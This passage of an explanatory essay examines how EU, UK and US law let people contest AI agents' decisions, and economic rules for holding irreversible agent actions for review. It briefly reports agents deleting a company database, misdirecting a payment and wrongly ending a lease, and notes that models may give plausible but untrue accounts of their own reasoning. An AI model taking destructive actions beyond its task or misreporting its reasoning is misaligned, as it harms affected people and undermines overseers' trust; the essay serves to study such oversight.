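The effect on her is easier to establish. The guidelines name the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect. Whether an effect is "similarly significant" depends more on the circumstances, such as how long it lasts and whether it shuts someone out of something important. Article 22 does not separately require the decision to be irreversible. It can cover a loan refusal that the bank could correct the next day, but it does not cover the permanent deletion of someone's holiday photos if a court considers the loss too minor.

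### An explanation within a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated the customer too risky. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

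The Court linked this explanation to the right to contest, because a person can hardly dispute a decision without knowing its basis. The explanation could show the tenant that the agent had read the payments for flat 12 instead of flat 21. But the property company can't simply ask the agent why it ended the lease. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may not be true. A record of the files the agent opened and the commands it sent would be better evidence of what it did.

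The explanation may also come after another family has moved into the flat. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request for information, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

### Contesting a decision does not suspend it

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give her at least the right to have a human step in, to express her view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

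Article 22(3) doesn't suspend a decision while someone contests it. The company may carry out the termination on Wednesday, receive the tenant's objection on Thursday and review it while her key remains off. The objection can restore her earlier position only if t<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>r</sub> < t<sub>c</sub>, the same condition as for an ordinary appeal. If the agent signs a contract with a new tenant on Friday, she has two days from the termination to get it reversed.

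Article 18 of the GDPR provides a kind of pause. A person who disputes the accuracy of her data can require the organisation to restrict use of the data while it checks them. If the tenant learned on Monday that the company had recorded her as three months behind, she could dispute the record, and the company would normally have to stop using it. There are exceptions, and a landlord might well invoke the one for legal claims. But the bigger obstacle is that she doesn't know about the record. The GDPR requires the company to tell her in general terms that it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, but it can do that in a privacy notice when she moves in, years before the agent makes this decision.

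Data protection authorities can also order an organisation to stop what it is doing. Reed and colleagues recall that Italy's authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. An authority could order the property company to stop its agent from ending any more leases. This would protect later tenants but would probably come too late for the tenant whose complaint prompted the order.

### A database, a payment and a lease

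The cancelled lease fits Article 22 better than PocketOS's deleted database or the misdirected $1,000 payment. The table assumes that all three happened in the EU.

| | Deleted database | Misdirected payment | Cancelled lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision about a person** | No, the agent was fixing a login problem | Doubtful, since the user had decided to pay | Yes, the agent judged that she hadn't paid |
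| **Solely automated** | Yes | Only the choice of phone number | Yes, if nobody considered her case |
| **Legal or similarly significant effect** | Not on a protected person's legal position, though renters were affected | Probably, since she lost $1,000 | Yes, she lost her lease |
| **Covered by Article 22** | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Yes |
| **What contesting could achieve** | Nothing under Article 22 | A review, but not the money | The lease, if the flat is still free |

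PocketOS has no rights under Article 22 because the GDPR protects individuals, not companies. The GDPR does protect the people who had booked cars, but the agent hadn't assessed any of them, so it is hard to say that it made a decision about them based on their data. Other parts of the GDPR would apply, because the accidental loss of personal data can be a breach that a company has to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. If the risk to people is high, the company has to tell them too, but both duties begin only after the deletion.

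In the payment case, the user chose the amount and the recipient, and the agent made its mistake in carrying out her choice. Her case would be stronger if the agent had decided on its own to pay an invoice. The GDPR also doesn't apply to what she does with data in her private life, so she would have to bring her claim against the agent's provider or perhaps the bank. If a court did apply Article 22, the provider could argue that she had consented or that the payment was necessary for its contract with her. She would then be entitled to have an employee review the payment, but the review wouldn't recover the money.

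The property company would need an exception for ending the lease, and it would probably struggle to find one. An employee could easily have made the decision, so full automation was hardly necessary. A sentence deep in the rental contract wouldn't normally count as explicit, freely given consent. The automated termination was therefore probably unlawful from the start, whether or not the tenant contests it.

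Whether that makes the termination invalid depends mostly on national contract and housing law. Housing law may help her more, because in many European countries a landlord can't evict a tenant without going to court, so she would get a hearing before losing the flat. Someone who rents a storage unit may not have that protection. Her partner, who lives in the flat but didn't sign the lease, may not be able to use Article 22, because the agent's decision was about the tenant.

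Article 22 thus covers an agent that makes a decision about a person and acts on it, but it mostly does not cover an agent that harms people while working on something else.

Some data protection authorities have begun to look at what agents can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes guidance that Spain's authority published in February 2026. Under the guidance, an organisation remains responsible for an agent that handles data on its behalf, however independently the agent works. The guidance also borrows a rule of thumb from computer security. Without human oversight, an agent shouldn't process untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and take actions that affect people, all at once. If the property company's agent reads emails from strangers, sees tenants' bank details and can end leases, the company would have to have an employee supervise it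 or remove one of these abilities. This precaution applies before the agent acts and doesn't depend on whether a later mistake counts as a "decision".

### The UK relaxes the ban

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive rule, in force since February 2026. For most solely automated decisions with a significant effect, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions and can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a "solely automated" decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

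In return, a company has to tell people about such decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. A British property company could therefore comply with data protection law while letting its agent end leases, which makes these safeguards more important for the tenant. But they have the same weakness as Article 22(3). The company can tell her after it has decided, and it doesn't have to wait for her response before acting.

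The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. The ICO considers organisations responsible for how their agents use personal data, but the report explores future developments and isn't formal guidance. According to Reed and colleagues, the ICO's AI guidance in July 2026 still covered only systems that predate generative AI, and its work on autonomous AI was at the research or consultation stage. A British company that wants to know whether its agent must pause before ending a lease would find no clear answer there.

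### The AI Act's stop button

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a way to stop an agent. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Reed and colleagues add that Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to believe the system poses a risk.

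These powers belong to the people who run the system. The Act doesn't let the tenant press the stop button or require anyone to press it when she complains. Article 86 gives affected people only a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it would also help someone whose file an employee had misread. But it doesn't include a right to contest the decision, and it applies only after the organisation has decided.

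Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, creditworthiness and public benefits, so it would cover a welfare agency's agent that closes cases. It would not cover an ordinary payment assistant or an agent that maintains a car rental database. It normally would not cover an agent that ends private leases either, though it might cover one that decides who may stay in social housing. Articles 14 and 86 would therefore usually not apply to any of the three actions in the table.

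The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. It adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 relies on the same classification, so it is unlikely to be of much use before December 2027. The assessments under Article 27 are also postponed.

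### What the EU may still change

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed replacing the right not to face automated decisions, in Article 22 of the GDPR, with a list of situations in which they are allowed. Under the proposal, a decision could have counted as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would have helped the property company, whose main difficulty is that an employee could have decided about the lease.

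The member states seem to have rejected the proposed change to Article 22. In February, they discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a digital rights network, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the new version of Article 22 had apparently disappeared from the draft, and welcomed this. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither the Society for Computers & Law's summary nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists a change to Article 22. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, but the Parliament could reopen the question.

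Other parts of the Council's position would indirectly affect people's ability to contest an agent's actions. According to Lewis Silkin, an organisation could treat a person's requests as excessive if it can show that the person intends only to harm it, for instance by sending many nearly identical requests. That could protect a company from large numbers of requests written by agents, but a company might also use the rule against a persistent tenant. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and would have to report it only if it is likely to pose a high risk to people. People whose bookings an agent deleted might then learn of the loss later, or not at all.

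The Data Act, another EU law, has a more direct rule on stopping software. Since September 2025 it has required certain smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, to include a way to stop or interrupt them. Because the stop is built into the program, it can work at the program's speed. But the rule applies only to agreements about sharing data, and its main purpose is to prevent further accidental transactions. It wouldn't have covered the tokens that the trading agent Lobstar Wilde sent to a stranger, and a stop after that single transfer would have come too late. The rule is also a shaky model for agents because the Commission has proposed deleting it in the same package, though it remains in force while negotiations continue.

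### Before or after the decision in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it has older laws on particular decisions, which differ in when the affected person gets a notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application normally has to tell the applicant within 30 days of receiving it and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. If the lender closes an existing account, it generally has 30 days after the closure to give notice. Notice after the decision does limited harm when a bank refuses a new loan, because the bank can still lend. If a bank's agent wrongly closes a credit line that a shop relies on to pay its staff, the explanation may arrive after wages are due.

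Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that wants to reject a job applicant because of a background report must first give her a copy of the report and a description of her rights. If the report lists a theft conviction that belongs to another woman with the same name, the applicant can point out the different date of birth while the job is still open. If the employer still rejects her, it must then send her another notice.

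The Act's weakness is that it doesn't say how long the employer has to wait between the two notices. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission once suggested five business days would be reasonable, and many employers follow this. But if the applicant disputes the report, the company that wrote it usually has 30 days to investigate. The employer doesn't have to keep the job open that long, so the investigation may clear her name after someone else has started work, and her best chance is to convince the employer directly.

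The early notice also applies only to reports from companies that supply them as a business. If the employer's own agent searches the web, finds the other woman's conviction and rejects the applicant, the Act normally doesn't apply. The Act's scope is in dispute. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold, a company whose AI rates candidates for employers, arguing that its ratings are reports under the Act. If they are right, employers would have to show candidates their ratings before using them as grounds for rejection.

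California's new privacy rules let people object even earlier. From January 2027, businesses that use technology in place of human judgement for important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs and loans, must tell people beforehand and usually let them opt out. A tenant could opt out when she moves in, before an agent has any reason to look at her rent, so she wouldn't have to notice a particular mistake in time.

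But a business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Replacing an earlier objection with an appeal is reasonable for a refused loan, but much less so when an agent ends a lease and lets the flat to someone else the same day. An opt-out can also come too late if the business has already begun to process the person's data, because it then has up to 15 business days to stop.

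Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. Businesses will have to tell people when they use AI for important decisions. After an unfavourable decision, they will have 30 days to explain it, and the person can then ask them to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. As under the credit rules, people learn what went wrong in their own case after the decision.

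### Do agents need new rules?

Nannini and colleagues argue that existing EU law already covers agents in principle. The AI Act doesn't define an agent, but agents meet its definition of an AI system. Which other laws apply depends on what an agent does, such as whose data it reads and whose contracts it changes. The researchers therefore advise a provider to begin by listing all of the agent's actions, the data and systems involved, and the people affected. For the property company's agent, this list would show that one of its commands can cause a tenant to lose her home.

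They also find a basis for earlier control in Article 14. If an assessment of a high-risk system shows that an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing the action afterwards isn't enough. The system then needs a control that works in time, such as confirmation before the action or, where possible, an undo. While it waits for confirmation, the agent could keep arranging repairs and hold back only the termination and whatever depends on it, such as the new tenant's contract.

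Reed and colleagues doubt that current supervision is adequate. Regulators mostly look at what a company did and ask it to explain what went wrong, which assumes that the company understands and controls its tools. But the property company may have bought its agent from a software firm that built it on someone else's model. The model's developer knows its weaknesses and the property company knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. Investigating one mistake may also reveal little about the next, because the agent may behave differently in a similar case.

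Reed and colleagues also argue that rules that only punish past mistakes can discourage the monitoring that would catch future ones. A company that monitors its agent closely creates evidence of its own failures. If it discovers a mistake too late to prevent harm but early enough for a regulator to hold it responsible, it may prefer not to look. Reed and colleagues want technical limits on what an agent can do, and supervisors who can follow its behaviour as it happens and perhaps suspend it. They expect other AI systems to do most of this monitoring. Their research received funding from Microsoft, which sells agents, though their proposals would bring such suppliers under more regulation.

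The two papers differ less than this suggests. Reed and colleagues think the basic tools of regulation are still appropriate, and they reject the idea that a company can blame its agent. They report that the Dutch tax authority similarly argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate against benefit applicants, and that the data protection authority dismissed the argument. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no general EU safety law requires developers to prevent harm from software agents that aren't high-risk. Both groups want limits that the model can't get around. For instance, an agent that only summarises emails should be technically unable to send or delete them.

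How much of this the law already requires is still disputed. Nannini and colleagues make a good case for high-risk systems, although the developer carries out the risk assessment and may conclude that a later review is enough. But their argument from Article 14 doesn't cover the database, the payment or an ordinary private lease. Reed and colleagues suggest that data protection law already requires technical limits on an agent's scope, which could help the tenant. The enforcement cases they cite, against Snap and H&M, are weak support. The H&M case was about managers' notes on employees' private lives, and the British regulator closed the Snap case after the company revised its risk assessment. New rules on timing seem necessary for agents outside the high-risk list.

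Reed and colleagues also propose a provisional standard under which an agent must perform at least as well as a human would. That would be a fair test of the agent's accuracy, but it could overlook its speed. An employee could have confused flats 12 and 21 too, but he might have taken a week to post a letter and arrange a lock change, and the tenant could have phoned him in that time.

Live supervision might not save the tenant's lease either. A supervisor might notice an agent that ended 300 leases in an hour, but a single termination for unpaid rent would look routine. The tenant may be the only person who can tell it is wrong, because she knows she paid.

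## When is it better to act first and review afterwards?

A landlord who gives a tenant a week to object before ending her lease loses little by waiting, but waiting can do far more harm when an agent is trying to stop something. Suppose a company's security agent notices at 3 a.m. that a program is encrypting the files on an office computer, which is how extortionists lock companies out of their data. The agent can disconnect the computer from the network within a second. If it first has to get an answer from the employee who uses the computer, the program may have locked every file the company has by the time she reads the message at breakfast.

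In such a case, delay can cause irreversible harm. American courts allow officials to act before a hearing in emergencies, as when the Supreme Court let Chicago officials destroy suspect poultry. But the agent may be wrong, because some legitimate backup programs also encrypt files. The company therefore needs a way to compare the harm from acting too early with the harm from acting too late.

### What is waiting worth?

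*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, which is the value of the information someone gains by waiting before an irreversible act.

Suppose a printing company's agent proposes to scrap an old press. One customer still orders work that only this press can do, and will decide within a month whether to renew the contract. With a probability of 0.6 the customer leaves, and the company gains 100 (in thousands of dollars) from the scrap metal and the free floor space. With a probability of 0.4 the customer wants to stay, and the company loses 120 because it no longer has the press. Scrapping the press now is worth

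0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

That is more than zero, so an agent that only compares scrapping the press with keeping it forever would scrap it. But the company can also wait a month, at a cost of 10. It then scraps the press if the customer leaves and keeps it otherwise, which is worth

0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

Waiting is better by 38, because the company avoids the loss of 120 and still gets the gain of 100 if the customer leaves.

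The result depends on the customer deciding within the month. If the customer won't decide until next year, the company will have spent 10 only to face the same gamble a month later, so waiting is worth only 2. The result also depends on scrapping the press being irreversible. If the company could buy the press back at a loss of 15, scrapping it now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 15 = 54, and the agent should go ahead.

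The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the idea with a forest that someone could clear for farming. The value of the crops is fairly certain, but nobody knows yet whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Clearing it now would rule out preserving it, so waiting is the only way to keep both choices open. A conventional analysis would only compare clearing the forest with preserving it for good. Including the option to wait makes the test stricter, because clearing the forest now must also be better than waiting.

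There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits for the rest of the world, mattered more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, respondents seemed to greatly value the chance to wait a year and learn more. They implicitly wanted compensation for giving up that chance equal to over 75% of what they would pay for the cleaner water.

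Waiting can also do lasting damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government that postpones action avoids spending money it can't recover, but irreversible warming continues. The security agent faces the same trade-off within minutes.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in Arrow and Fisher's model information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. The printing company, for example, will hear from its customer anyway. Most agent actions don't work this way. When an agent is about to pay the wrong person, waiting alone won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to alert a person who can recognise it.

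### A rule for holds

Suppose a construction company's agent pays supplier invoices of $50,000 each. Occasionally a fraudster sends a forged invoice with his own account number, and the money is gone as soon as it arrives. The company considers holding every payment for three days and telling the real supplier which account the money is going to. Four quantities determine whether this is worthwhile:

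- **p** is the chance that the action is wrong.
- **q** is the chance that a valid objection stops a wrong action in time.
- **L** is the loss that nobody can recover if the wrong action goes ahead.
- **c** is the cost of delaying a correct action.

A hold prevents a loss only if the payment is wrong and someone stops it, so it saves p × q × L on average. It costs c whenever the payment is correct, or (1 − p) × c on average. The hold therefore pays if

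p × q × L > (1 − p) × c.

If 1% of the invoices are forged and suppliers stop 60% of those payments, the hold saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $300 per payment. Dividing by 0.99 gives a break-even c of about $303. The company should hold its payments if the delay only costs three days' interest, about $21 at 5% a year. If a supplier won't deliver concrete until the money arrives, and idle workers cost $4,000, the company shouldn't hold that payment, but it could phone the supplier instead.

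Without notice, the supplier has no reason to object until the payment is overdue, so q is close to zero. If the company delayed every payment and only one forged invoice in 200 was discovered during the three days, q would be 0.5% and the break-even c would fall to about $2.50.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the 60% is a guess. The company could estimate q by planting forged invoices as a test and counting how many payments its suppliers stop. Until it does, it can't tell whether its hold is worth $300 or $2.50 per payment.

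The rule can also help in choosing the length of a hold, because a longer hold usually raises both q and c. For example, costs could rise quickly if longer delays make some suppliers postpone deliveries.

| Hold | q | c | Loss prevented per payment | Cost of delay per payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | $5 | $50 | $5 | $45 |
| 1 day | 50% | $100 | $250 | $99 | $151 |
| 3 days | 60% | $450 | $300 | $446 | −$146 |

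A one-day hold is best here, because most suppliers who object do so within a day. The best hold for deleted databases may well be longer, since few customers need a deletion to become final quickly, so a delay like Railway's 48 hours would inconvenience few of them.

The rule assumes that nobody stops a correct payment. If suppliers wrongly objected to 2% of correct payments, and each false alarm cost $5,000 to sort out, that would add an average of $100 to the cost of each correct payment, and the break-even c would fall from $303 to $203. The rule also adds up costs that fall on different people. The company would save c by abolishing the hold, but if a mistaken payment left a small supplier unpaid and bankrupt, the supplier would bear much of L. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore choose holds that are too short.

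### Disconnect now, wipe later

By the same rule, however, the security agent should disconnect the computer first and let people review the decision in the morning. Suppose 10% of its alarms are false, a mistaken disconnection costs $500 in interrupted work, and a real attack does $40,000 of damage while the agent waits. Even if someone objected in time to every false alarm, a hold would save an average of 0.1 × $500 = $50 per alarm and cost an average of 0.9 × $40,000 = $36,000.

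But the agent might also try to wipe the computer to remove the attacker's program. If the alarm is false, this could destroy $30,000 worth of work that nobody had backed up. With q at 60%, holding the wipe saves 0.1 × 0.6 × $30,000 = $1,800 per alarm. The computer is already offline, so the attack can't spread, and waiting only leaves one employee without a computer until someone has looked at it. If that costs $200, the hold costs 0.9 × $200 = $180 on average, which is less than it saves, so the agent should wait for the review before wiping the computer.

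If the agent disconnects the computer first, delaying the wipe does little harm. This works only if the disconnection is reversible. If the computer monitors patients' heart rates in a hospital, a patient could die because it was disconnected, so the agent should call a nurse before it does anything else.

At 3 a.m. no employee can decide within a second whether there is an emergency, so the company must decide in advance which commands the agent may use without asking. If someone can reverse all of those commands later, a false alarm wastes only a few hours' work, even if an attacker triggers it.

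### What changes once someone objects?

Judges make a similar comparison when someone asks them to stop an action before trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, put it into a formula. A manufacturer of surgical staplers had abruptly dropped its American distributor, who still had at least $10 million worth of unsold staplers. The distributor wanted a court to keep the contract in force until the trial. Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote that a court should grant such an injunction only if

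P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>.

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to her if the court refuses the injunction, and H<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. These correspond roughly to p, L and c in the rule for holds. The formula has no q because, by the time a judge applies it, someone has already objected, and the judge can stop the action.

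An objection also makes a mistake more likely. Only 1% of the construction company's invoices are forged, but if a supplier replies that the account isn't hers, the chance may be 40% or more. Stopping that payment while someone checks is then worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than

0.4 × $50,000 / 0.6 ≈ $33,333.

Before the objection, the limit was about $303. The company can therefore justify a much longer pause for the few disputed payments than for the rest.

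Posner didn't offer his formula as a new legal standard, and he acknowledged that judges usually can't put numbers on these quantities. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls his efforts "an abomination in theory and practice" and argues for keeping econometrics out of procedural decisions. The objection seems stronger for courts than for companies. A judge deciding one dispute can hardly know whether the plaintiff's chance of winning is 40% or 60%, whereas a company that makes thousands of similar payments can count its mistakes. But a precise figure for c may still get more attention than a rough guess at L, even where L matters far more.

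### Liability or rules in advance

The distributor's loss was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and probably couldn't have paid damages after the trial. Whether the person who causes harm can pay for it is also one of four factors in Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, which asks when the law should make people pay for harm afterwards and when it should regulate their conduct beforehand:

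1. **Knowledge.** If the company knows more than the regulator about the risk and how to reduce it, liability works better because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed what the company owns, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
3. **Chance of a lawsuit.** The same is true if victims may not notice the harm, can't prove who caused it or don't sue.
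4. **Administrative costs.** Liability usually costs less to run, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, whereas regulators have to supervise careful companies too.

Suppose a start-up with $200,000 sells clinics an agent that deletes outdated patient records. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent deletes current records as well and causes $5 million of harm, for an expected harm of $50,000. The start-up could prevent this by keeping a copy of everything for 90 days, at a cost of $10,000 a year. But it can't lose more than it owns, and if there is only a 50% chance that anyone successfully sues, its expected bill is

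0.01 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $1,000.

Liability alone therefore gives the start-up no financial reason to spend $10,000, even though this would prevent five times as much harm. A rule requiring the copies would solve this problem. The rule shouldn't also specify how the agent decides which records are outdated, because the start-up probably understands that better than a regulator.

Shavell concludes that liability suits the ordinary accidents that people sue over, while serious dangers to health or the environment call for direct regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) uses a formal model to show that neither is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators don't know enough to require exactly the right care, and liability is too weak when companies can escape paying. The law could require the start-up to keep copies and also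 to pay for harm that the copies don't prevent, such as when a clinic can't treat anyone for a day because its records are offline.

These factors affect how careful companies will be, but they don't settle whether the people affected should have a say. A regulator could require copies of patients' records without requiring anyone to tell the patients that an agent is about to delete the originals. A patient may know that a file marked as outdated is still current, but she could object to its deletion only if another rule required someone to notify her.

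### Publish first, answer for it later

American free speech law firmly prefers punishment after publication to prior restraint, which is a government order forbidding publication in advance. It does so even though nobody can unpublish an article once people have read it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that attacked Jews as a group and accused the police chief of taking part in graft and having illicit relations with gangsters. A state law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The county attorney, whom the paper had accused of failing to act, sued under this law after nine issues, and a judge permanently banned the paper.

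The state didn't have to prove that any article was false. The publisher could defend himself only by showing that the articles were true and published with good motives. If he started another paper that criticised officials, he risked punishment unless he could justify it to the court. The Supreme Court called this "the essence of censorship" and struck down the order. Officials could still sue for libel afterwards. The Court allowed exceptions only in rare cases, such as when an article reveals the location of troops in wartime.

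The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) tested this preference against a claim of serious harm. The government wanted to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Within four days of the hearing, the Court decided that the government hadn't overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice White was confident that publication would substantially damage the public interest, but he voted to allow it and noted that the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers later. Justice Stewart joined him because he couldn't say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

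Justice Brennan rejected even the temporary orders that had kept the documents out of print while judges heard the government's objection. Those orders worked much like a holding period. In his view, the government had to prove its case before it could get any delay.

In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court came closer to a calculation. To protect a murder suspect's right to a fair trial, a judge had banned reports of his confession. The justices considered how serious and how likely the harm was, whether milder measures would prevent it, and whether the ban would work. They doubted the ban would work because the crime had happened in a community of 850 people, where rumours would spread even without newspapers. The question of whether the ban would work resembles q, since stopping the newspapers achieves little if the jurors hear about the confession anyway.

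Delay can also harm the publisher and the public. In *CBS v. Davis* (1994, on FindLaw), a South Dakota judge stopped CBS from showing footage that a worker had secretly filmed in a meat-packing plant. The state's highest court planned to hear the case six weeks later, but U.S. Supreme Court Justice Blackmun, acting alone, lifted the ban on the day of the planned broadcast. He reasoned that an indefinite delay would irreparably harm the news media. If CBS had broken the law, the meat packer could claim damages afterwards.

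In terms of the rule for holds, these judges treat c as very high and distrust the government's estimates of p and L. That is sensible when the person asking for the delay is the target of the criticism, as the Minneapolis county attorney was. But someone falsely accused in an article can get money or a correction only after people have read it.

The First Amendment doesn't stop a clinic from holding its own agent's emails for an hour, because it restrains the government and not private companies. A statute that made every agent wait a day before posting online would be much harder to defend, since it would also delay political criticism that people had asked their agents to post.

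A company or association that lets anyone pause its agent should still consider who might use this power. Suppose a tenants' association has an agent publish safety reports on local flats, and one report says a landlord's boilers leak carbon monoxide. If his objection automatically stopped publication, he could keep his tenants from learning about the danger. The association could instead send him the report a few hours before publication and let him point out errors, such as a boiler he replaced last week, without letting him block it.
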